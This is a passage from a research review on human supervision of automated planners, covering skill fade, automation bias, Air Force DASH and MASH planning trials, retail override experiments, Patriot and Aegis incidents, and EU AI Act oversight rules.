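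Several results suggest that supervisors do better when the automation leaves them a real decision. In the experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified targets, and people responded to a monitoring task faster when they kept control of the weapon than when the computer controlled everything. Vogl and colleagues' Army aviators also scored better on understanding when they themselves decided on each handoff to the software, though the wording of one question may explain part of the difference.

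Manzey and colleagues report that Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the opposite in an earlier version of the life-support task. People who lost an aid that acted unless they vetoed it coped better than people who lost one that only gave advice. They had also spent more time checking their aid's diagnoses. The veto gave them a fixed period in which to check, whereas people with the advisory aid could move on sooner, so time to check may have mattered more than the degree of automation.

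Approving a plan is a real decision, but it can take almost no thought. The supervisors most likely to lose track of the situation are therefore inexperienced people who receive finished plans and stop looking at the data behind them. It is much less certain whether experienced dispatchers do the same.

### A decisive test of plan approval

To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign working dispatchers to four versions of the same software. One would show the current weather, another would also predict storms, a third would propose a route for approval, and the last would file the route unless the dispatcher objected. Each group would use its version for several weeks, with the same flights and the same time per flight, so that nobody had more opportunity to check.

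The researchers would measure the quality of routes on ordinary days and ask dispatchers about the weather and the plan at random moments, sometimes with the screens on and sometimes with them off. They would then introduce two problems. In one, the airspace would close after the software had proposed a sound route. In the other, the software would propose a route through a gap that was about to close. If dispatchers handled the closure well but missed the bad route, the result would fit both the nuclear results and the worry about planners. Afterwards, the researchers would ask each dispatcher what they had checked and seen, as Manzey and colleagues did. They would also switch off the software twice, once during a busy period and once with a fresh problem on a calm day, to distinguish lost awareness from lost skill.

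Researchers could test each dispatcher's response to a first failure only once, because seeing a bad plan would put the dispatcher on guard. Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people more strongly than long runs of correct advice. The study would therefore need separate groups of about 64 dispatchers each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. Four groups would require 256 dispatchers, or 512 if the study used two problems and gave each dispatcher only one.

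If the lumberjack effect applies to planners, the group that receives a route should be less aware of the situation than the group that sees predictions, and the dispatchers who lose the most awareness should be the ones who miss the bad route. If both groups are equally aware but dispatchers still accept the bad route, something other than lost awareness must be the cause, perhaps how they weigh the planner's advice against what they know.

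## Whether planning skill fades when a machine makes the plans

People often do worse at a thinking task after software has been doing it for them, but the evidence comes mostly from arithmetic, navigation, medicine and programming. The experiment closest to route planning lasted nine weeks and tested students. Researchers do not seem to have followed working dispatchers or schedulers long enough to learn whether their planning gets worse.

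### Lost, rusty or never learned

Suppose an airline switches off its planner for a day and three dispatchers produce equally poor routes. One used to plan well but has lost the skill. Another is only rusty and will recover after a few flights. The third joined after the airline bought the planner and never learned to plan without it. Their scores out of 100 might look like this:

| | Before the planner | First manual plan | Fifth manual plan |
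|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the skill | 80 | 55 | 60 |
| Rusty | 80 | 55 | 79 |
| Never learned | No score | 55 | 60 |

To tell them apart, researchers need scores from before the airline adopted the planner and from several consecutive manual plans afterwards. Most studies of fading skill lack one or the other. The difference matters to the airline because a rusty dispatcher may need only a few easy flights to warm up, while the other two need training. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice covered both the veterans and their successors, but findings about one group are weak evidence about the other.

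### Why planning may fade faster than flying

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) report in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that pilots who had learned to scan the instruments and handle the controls well could still do so, but were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained, working out their position and doing mental arithmetic.

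Planning a route is more like the second group of skills. It also gives less feedback than flying does. A pilot who drifts off course can see the error on an instrument within seconds, but a dispatcher who forgets to compare the winds may never find out. Planning problems also vary, so a dispatcher might go most of a year without routing a flight around a line of summer thunderstorms.

People who supervise an automated planner still practice part of the job. Dispatchers who approve its routes, for example, read forecasts and learn which airspace tends to close. But they get less practice at thinking of alternatives and comparing them, so those skills are probably the most likely to fade.

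### Nine weeks with a slide rule

Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, first interviewed pilots about planning flights. The pilots identified calculation and estimation as skills that are hard for novices and depend on practice. Volz then tested those skills in undergraduates who had never planned a flight.

The students learned to use an E6-B, a circular slide rule for flight calculations, and trained until they got every question right on a practice test. They then attended five sessions, two weeks apart, and answered six questions in each. One question asked how long it would take to fly 524 nautical miles at a ground speed of 125 knots. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In between, one group kept using it, another alternated between the slide rule and a tablet that did the same calculations, and the third used only the tablet. Of the 59 students who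 started, 46 finished.

| | Slide rule throughout | Alternating | Tablet in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 18 | 12 | 16 |
| Longest gap between slide rule sessions | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Correct in the first session | 70% | 83% | 77% |
| Correct in the last session | 50% | 47% | 37% |

The tablet group's score fell by 40 percentage points, twice as much as the score of students who always used the slide rule (p = 0.045). The difference was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. The tablet group also found the last session more demanding than the first, while the slide rule group found it slightly less demanding.

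The result is weaker than it looks. The tablet group happened to start 7 points ahead, which accounts for about a third of the difference between the two declines. A simple t-test on the final scores alone gives p of about 0.17. The slide rule group also got much worse despite practicing every two weeks. Their score dropped between the first two sessions and then stayed level, so they may never have learned the method well. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, so they may have been practicing their mistakes.

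The experiment also had no group that did nothing between the first and last sessions, so it suggests that using the tablet is worse practice than using the slide rule, but can't show whether it is any better than no practice. The students followed exact instructions on the tablet, which gave them little reason to think about the calculation.

None of the questions asked students to choose a route, so the experiment tested only a small part of planning. It is still relevant to supervisors because the pilots said they left exact calculations to software but used these skills to check the answer against a rough estimate. An aircraft that burns 7.5 gallons an hour for 3 hours 20 minutes needs 25 gallons. If someone mistypes the time as 5 hours 20 minutes, the software will correctly calculate 40 gallons, and a pilot who no longer makes estimates may accept it.

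### Airline pilots who could fly but lost their place

Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew with different amounts of automation while the researchers recorded their errors and asked them every two minutes or so what they were thinking about.

The pilots handled the aircraft fairly well by hand, although only two of them said they ever practiced with all the automation off. On the arrival, they left their assigned course once in 96 opportunities without the autopilot and never in 48 with it. They strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 18 times in 96 without it and 4 times in 48 with it. Casner and colleagues called this rustiness. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of manual landing approaches by 126 randomly selected airline pilots, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, stated in its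 subtitle, that automation erodes fine motor skills too.

Navigation went much worse. Without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route and shows it on a map, 7 of the 16 pilots misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and 6 then failed to fly the published heading. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. Nearly all of them could still tune and follow the old radio equipment, but they made mistakes because they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Dispatchers do similar work when they revise a route.

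The researchers also disabled the warning system and introduced instrument faults. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and those five strayed from their altitude. A supervisor could similarly sense that a route is odd without knowing how to find the fault.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), though with 16 pilots the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they let their attention drift. But less careful pilots might both daydream more and navigate worse, even if their skills had never declined.

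The study has no earlier scores for these pilots, only their recollection that they were once trained thoroughly. It also has no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by hand. The pilots attempted most of the navigation tasks only once, so some may have been rusty and might have done much better on a second approach.

### Doctors after AI arrived

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported the best-known evidence of skill loss from AI in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors then used the software for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become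 cancer, in 28.4 percent of the 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent of the 648 after (p = 0.009).

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients in the two periods differed and that it is unclear whether patients in the second period were assigned to unaided colonoscopy at random. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season or a trend already under way could explain the decline in detection. However, the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and this difference would be expected to raise detection. The detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change.

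Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still performing colonoscopies regularly and may have become used to looking less carefully. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when they had this kind of software.

If the cause is a habit, doctors might recover once the software is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested this in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

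| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly from the first period to the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline might have been temporary. However, the experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable help from the software, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The margin of error also allows for a fall in their rate from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

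*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years, with the software in half of the examination rooms. Their detection rate in the rooms without it did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, although three more years of practice may have helped.

These studies are weak evidence about planning software. The software in them points at something on the screen, and the doctor still does the whole examination. For a dispatcher, that is more like getting an alert about a growing storm than getting a finished route. Planning software takes over more of the thinking, so it might harm skill more, but the Polish result can't show how much.

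### Learning a skill with the machine's help

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when software does the work during training. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. More than half had at least seven years' experience, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and then took a quiz without AI.

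Programmers who had the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it (p = 0.01), according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without the assistant had made more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how.

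Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Twelve programmers came to depend on it to write or fix their code, and they scored an average of about 33 percent. Another 12 asked it to explain the code or the ideas behind it, and they scored an average of about 69 percent, roughly the same as people who worked without AI. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the second group may already have been more interested in learning.

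A new dispatcher might learn little by approving route A, and more by asking why the planner ranked it above route B. But the programmers in Anthropic's study took their quiz minutes after the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that the study can't show whether the gap in scores would last. A dispatcher also has years to catch up.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to planning, in which 124 people had to arrange six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. Each puzzle was a small planning problem with hard constraints and no objective function, and only one of the 720 possible orders was correct. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each time they asked the AI for help, they learned the correct place of one object and lost part of a point.

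In the last phase, people who had received cheap help were as accurate as people who had received none, but took 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92 (p = 0.01). The groups had started out about equally good at these puzzles, and all improved, so cheap help seems to have slowed their learning rather than reduced the skill they already had.

Wu and colleagues found that the number of requests for help did not predict how much people improved, after accounting for initial ability and independent effort. People who spent more of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. As with the programmers, more capable or determined people may have chosen to work this way.

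*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) offers evidence from outside the laboratory, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern linked to AI use was associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who also appeared on the rosters of two major contests. The study attributes this difference to contests that ban AI selecting people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. If so, a manual planning test for newly hired dispatchers could show which of them had learned to plan, but it would not teach the others.

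### When a faded skill is no loss

Some of these skills lasted well, and others may not be worth keeping. A pilot with a tablet and a spare does not need to be quick with a slide rule. An airline might also decide that nobody needs to devise custom routes by hand. If Flyways failed, Alaska's dispatchers could go back to their old list of standard routes.

This argument works for skills that people need only as a backup, provided there is another backup, but it works less well for skills they use to judge the planner's output. A dispatcher who will never again calculate fuel by hand still needs to notice when the planner's figure is far too low. Pilots told Volz that they had learned to notice such errors by doing the calculations by hand first. If that is right, dropping hand calculation from training because it seems useless could make people worse at noticing the planner's errors.

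Automation could also improve planning skill by giving people time for harder problems. A dispatcher who no longer spends the morning on routine routes could work out which flights to cancel before a snowstorm. But people do not automatically spend the free time on such work. In a study by Casner and colleagues, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer navigated and 5 percent when they navigated themselves. An airline that wanted the benefit would probably have to assign dispatchers the harder problems.

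### Practice, simulators and planning first

The obvious remedy is to have dispatchers plan some flights by hand. Volz's results suggest that this should happen often and include feedback. Students who used the slide rule every two weeks stopped getting worse after the second session but did not regain what they had lost. Those who used it every four weeks ended only 10 points above the tablet group, a difference that could be due to chance. Experienced dispatchers might need less practice than students who had just learned a method.

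Practice also has to vary. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who said they had practiced dealing with puzzling instruments in recent training handled the faults no better than the others. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures. Similarly, a dispatcher who drills one storm pattern every month might handle a different one no better than a dispatcher who hasn't drilled.

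Simulators make it easier to vary the problems, and Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based ones can maintain this kind of skill in pilots. For dispatchers, a simulator could be as simple as last month's flights with the original forecasts. They would plan a route, then see the planner's route and the actual weather, including whether the gap between two storms had closed. This would take staff time but no fuel.

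Dispatchers could also draft a plan before they see the planner's. This looks promising because people in the puzzle and programming studies who did more of the thinking themselves learned more, but neither study randomly assigned people to work alone first. The best evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' experiment, which randomly assigned the price of help. Each request cost one group about 1.5 cents of their bonus and another about 2.7 cents. The group charged more per request later solved puzzles in 87 seconds on average, compared with 112 seconds for the other group (p < 0.01), and was just as accurate. A small obstacle to getting help may therefore be enough to protect learning, at least for an hour.

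Casner and colleagues also suggest teaching people to follow the automation's work more actively, but they doubt whether people can keep paying attention to a system that rarely fails.

### How little is known about working planners

No field study appears to have compared the manual planning of dispatchers, schedulers or military staff before and after years of using an optimization-based planner. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers on how people work with automation. They note that this research has mostly studied physical control tasks, often in emergencies, and question how far it applies to office work.

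Employers' records are unlikely to show whether planning skill is fading. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use show people applying the skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. An airline's records, for example, would show which routes its dispatchers approved and how much fuel the flights burned. The routes and fuel use could improve every year even if the dispatchers were losing the ability to plan a route themselves.

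Researchers can best measure dispatchers' manual planning skill before the planner arrives. Alaska's dispatchers and the staff of the FAA's en route centers already have planners, so it is too late to do this for many of them. Researchers could still randomly assign new dispatchers to train with or without the planner, then test how well both groups plan by hand a few years later.

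## Whether human approval still improves on the planner alone

Field experiments have found that having a person approve each plan can make the results better or worse than letting the planner act alone. Which happens seems to depend on whether the person knew something the software did not. In the US Air Force's recent trials of planning software, the programs were much faster than people, and the best ones produced far fewer unworkable plans. But the Air Force's accounts include no figure for how many of the programs' bad plans people caught.

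To find out whether a supervisor improves the plans, researchers have to compare the supervised planner with the same planner running without supervision, not just with people who plan by hand. A dispatcher using Flyways could choose much better routes than a dispatcher without it, but still worse routes than Flyways would have produced alone.

### Plans in under a minute

In 2025 the Air Force held three trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in combat. In DASH 1 the tools suggested what to do about a unit on the battlefield, in DASH 2 they chose weapons for targets, and in DASH 3 they drew up whole courses of action, such as how to protect a drifting ship. Some tools may have relied on language models instead of an optimizer, but their users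 still had to judge finished recommendations.

Battle managers decided seven times faster with the DASH 1 tools, and the software made about as many errors as people did, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. The battle managers always worked without the tools first and then faced similar scenarios with them, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

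DVIDS, the US military's news service, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action in DASH 3 were "viable and tactically valid" and that the software took less than a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

This comparison favors the machine in several ways. The 97 percent is the best result among tools built by seven teams, while the 48 percent describes people's typical performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations but also had to plan for ships, satellites and electronic warfare. They had to absorb about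 20 pages of briefing material, which they often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the same material beforehand so its software could read it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

People may do better against an optimizer when they know the work. On aircraft carrier decks, Ryan and colleagues' integer linear program (an optimizer that makes whole-number choices, such as which catapult each plane uses) had mixed results against experts' rules of thumb. But that comparison was between two ways of making a schedule, so it doesn't show whether an expert reviewing the optimizer's schedules would have improved them.

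### Subtle errors in a long list

In the Air Force's DASH 2 wargame, planning tools produced far more solutions than a person could read. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to read 6,000.

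The software ranked its solutions, so a battle manager could read only the top three for each problem. That would be 60 solutions and take ten minutes. However, the software's ranking would then determine which solutions the battle manager checks. If the software doesn't account for the weather, neither will its ranking, and the top three may all share the same flaw.

Something like this happened in DASH 2. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the machines' plans would not have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that the errors were subtle, so correcting them takes more expertise. Claude concluded that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable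 future.

The software's reliability could change quickly. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. A supervisor who had learned to expect three bad recommendations in ten would then be looking for fewer than one in ten, and the errors would probably be of a different kind.

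### What the Air Force has not reported

In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger trial called MASH, which linked the three types of tool from the earlier trials. One identified what was on the battlefield, another matched weapons to it, and a third produced courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that early results again showed much faster decisions, though analysis was still under way. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said a team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take.

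That is a large gain in output, but the supervisor also has five or six times as many plans to judge in an hour. The tools are also linked, so if the first one misidentifies a friendly aircraft as an enemy, the others can produce a workable plan for attacking it, and a supervisor who checks only fuel, timing and weapons will find nothing wrong.

Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes the battle managers in MASH as expert evaluators who tested the software's logic and reported its limitations to developers sitting behind them. The number and quality of the plans rose in the second week. This shows that people can help developers improve a planner, which is different from catching its bad plans in use.

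None of these accounts of DASH and MASH reports how often people caught a bad plan or rejected a good one. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says the DASH 2 organizers compared people working alone with people using the software, measuring speed, quantity and quality. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH trial in which software tracked how the battle managers' work progressed in each run. Such measures can show that a team is faster or better with software than without it, but not whether its members improved on the software's own plans.

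### How good the supervisor has to be

Judging by the DASH 3 figures, a supervisor could find it hard to improve on the best tool. If the tool produces 100 plans, 97 of them viable, and the supervisor rejects all three bad ones but also some good ones, the result depends on what replaces the rejected plans. The supervisor could make new ones, of which 48 percent would be viable, or ask the software for its next suggestion, which might have a 97 percent chance of being viable.

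| Good plans rejected by mistake | Viable plans if the supervisor makes the replacements | Viable plans if the software makes the replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 96.9 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 93.2 | 99.6 |

A supervisor who replaces three good plans by hand does slightly worse than no supervisor, even after catching every bad plan. If the software were right only 70 percent of the time, a supervisor who caught all 30 bad plans in 100 could replace as many as 27 good ones and still do better than the software alone. As the planner improves, the supervisor therefore needs to be better at telling good plans from bad ones, or able to reject a plan without having to write its replacement.

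The last column is optimistic, because software that fails to account for clouds once will probably do so again. The 48 percent may also be too low for battle managers doing familiar work. A viable plan can still be a poor one. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told DVIDS that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A count of viable plans would not capture a supervisor's improvements to those plans.

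### When staff overrule an optimizer

Some companies have tested taking away their staff's power to overrule software. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports the test closest to a supervised planner, which took place at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Each week, Zalando's software forecasts how much of each product the company would sell in each country at 15 possible discounts. An optimizer then picks the discounts that should earn the most profit, subject to limits such as a maximum weekly price change. Managers who specialize in one type of clothing can override these discounts. Their overrides covered about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue.

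The managers may know about a trend that has not yet shown up in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, whereas the optimizer can set a different one for each.

In the first experiment, on 32,000 products, the researchers blocked some of the managers' overrides that the company's formula predicted would do badly, and profit rose. In the second, on 650,000 products, they blocked overrides of every kind. Revenue fell and profit did not change significantly overall, but managers' overrides did increase profit when the formula predicted they would do well.

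Zalando could therefore do better by having software keep the good overrides and block the bad ones than by trusting either the managers or the optimizer completely. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, but they assigned products at random and reported some results that favored the managers and some that favored the optimizer. The main difference from a dispatcher's job is that Zalando's managers choose which prices to look at and don't have to approve the other 93 percent.

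Overrides were more costly at a car-parts retailer, where Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that letting merchants overrule a data-driven tool reduced profitability by almost 6 percent (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*). The merchants did better with products whose sales were still growing, for which the tool had little historical data. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarizes research at another large retailer, where managers improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain, but made them worse when under pressure from other people with a stake in the result.

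In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, which on the whole made packing slower. Some had seen a better solution, while others wanted to avoid a complicated one. The overrides still helped show what the algorithm got wrong, and Alibaba then tried a new algorithm that predicted when packers would switch to a larger box and changed its instructions in advance. For the packages it targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

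Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly varied whether managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm assigned them. Managers may know which analyst is good at which kind of case, and an algorithm can use that knowledge only if somebody has recorded it. But the managers made the assignments themselves, so the experiment does not show how well they would have checked the algorithm's assignments.

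### People and AI systems together

Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force researcher who worked on DASH, told the Dayton Daily News that teams of people and machines would outperform either working alone. In many experiments on other tasks, such teams have on average not outperformed the better of the two working alone.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

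When the AI system alone was more accurate than people, adding a person made the results worse. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When people were more accurate, the combination tended to do better than either alone. In identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 percent, the AI system 73 percent, and the combination 90 percent. This is probably because people who know a subject well can also tell when the AI system is wrong.

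This is discouraging for supervisors of a planner that outperforms them, but the experiments differ from plan approval. Most asked people to choose among a few fixed answers. Combinations did better when people had to create something, such as text, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Approving or rejecting route A resembles choosing a fixed answer, while redrawing part of it resembles creating something. The averages also count every mistake equally, although stopping one aircraft from flying into a closing gap could outweigh making many routes slightly worse.

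*Fostering Human Learning Is Crucial for Boosting Human-AI Synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of the same experiments, offers a more hopeful explanation. In most of the experiments, people were never told whether their answers were right. Combinations of person and machine did relatively better when people got this feedback, and tended to beat both the person and the machine alone when people also received explanations. Researchers had not randomly assigned feedback across the experiments, so some other difference between them may explain the result. If feedback is the cause, dispatchers are at a disadvantage, because they seldom learn what would have happened on the route they turned down.

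### Patriot and Aegis

The harm from weak supervision is clearest in air defense. The Patriot missile system classifies aircraft and missiles as friendly or hostile and can fire at the hostile ones. It does not search for the best plan, so its record is indirect evidence about planners. But its operators, like a planner's supervisor, have to decide quickly whether to accept a machine's conclusion.

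During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes the incidents to the way the Army ran the system as well as to the system itself. Army guidance made automatic firing the default. Training emphasized repetitive drills over judgment, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged operators to trust it.

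In some of the 2003 incidents, however, Patriot was in a mode that required a person to confirm each engagement, and that person confirmed a wrong identification. Requiring approval was not enough when the operators had little training in questioning what they were approving.

The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as Patriot, including firing without human input, but according to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy organized the work differently. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is running automatically. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning and told them to send aircraft to look at the contact if there was time.

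In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported that it was military and descending.

These cases can't show which service had the better approach, because wartime shootdowns are rare, the two services faced different threats, and the deadliest error happened on the system with more human control. They do show that people can err both by accepting a wrong output from the machine, as Patriot's operators did, and by acting against a correct one, as the *Vincennes* crew did. Training supervisors only to be more skeptical would reduce the first kind of error but might increase the second.

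Some military writers expect the Patriot problem to spread to planning. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* warns that officers may trust polished plans that they did not build and cannot easily check, and that an enemy could exploit this with decoys and false signals. It proposes shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information while keeping the experienced officers who can challenge the software's plans. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle management programs, would limit the software instead. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people can check its work if its tasks are narrow enough that they have a good idea of what the answer should look like. By that standard, people might be able to check a ranked list of weapons for one target but might not be able to check a course of action that combines aircraft, ships and satellites.

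### What European law asks of supervisors

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers.

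As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it to December 2, 2027 for systems with certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, it will not apply to many of the planners discussed here. The Act exempts military systems, and aircraft and their equipment come mainly under separate aviation law. European Commission guidelines from 2025 also exclude some software that only speeds up established optimization methods. A scheduler that assigns repair crews on an electricity network could be covered, depending on how it works and whether the network's safety relies on it.

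Where Article 14 applies, it will require that people be able to oversee a system, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias also helps only modestly, since it reduced commission errors but not omission errors among the students in Skitka's study.

### When a human check adds value

Supervisors are most likely to improve on a good planner when they have knowledge that the planner lacks. Zalando's managers knew about fashions, some of Alibaba's packers saw a better way to fill a box, and a dispatcher may have just heard from a pilot that the gap on route A is narrowing.

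Suppose 4 in 100 of an airline's planned routes are bad, 3 because the forecast is wrong and 1 because of a mistake about a runway. A dispatcher notices three-quarters of the faults that the available evidence reveals. If the dispatcher has only the planner's forecast, the three forecast errors are invisible, and an average of 3.25 bad routes get through. Fresh reports from pilots that reveal those errors would cut the average to 1. Adding a second dispatcher with the same old forecast would help much less, lowering it only to about 3.06 even if the two worked independently.

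Supervisors also need time to use what they know, both to check the plan and to replace it. The earlier calculation showed that checking is not always worth the delay. A pilot's report that arrives two minutes before the deadline helps only if the dispatcher can switch to route B at once.

Finally, human approval improves on the planner only if the supervisor makes different errors. Many of Layton and colleagues' pilots overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast, which the computer also failed to account for, so their approval offered little protection against it. But different errors help only if someone can tell which is right when the person and the machine disagree. On the *Vincennes*, the crew's account of the airliner differed from the computer's, and the wrong one prevailed. When the two disagree, an airline could therefore get more evidence, such as the latest radar image, before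 either overrules the other.

Few of a planner's proposals will meet all these conditions, so asking a person to approve every one may waste most of the effort. An airline could instead give dispatchers more time for each route by sending them only those that would change if the forecast changed slightly, or those with a new report since the planner ran. But a brittle planner may fail to flag some doubtful routes, so the airline would also have to send dispatchers some routes chosen at random.
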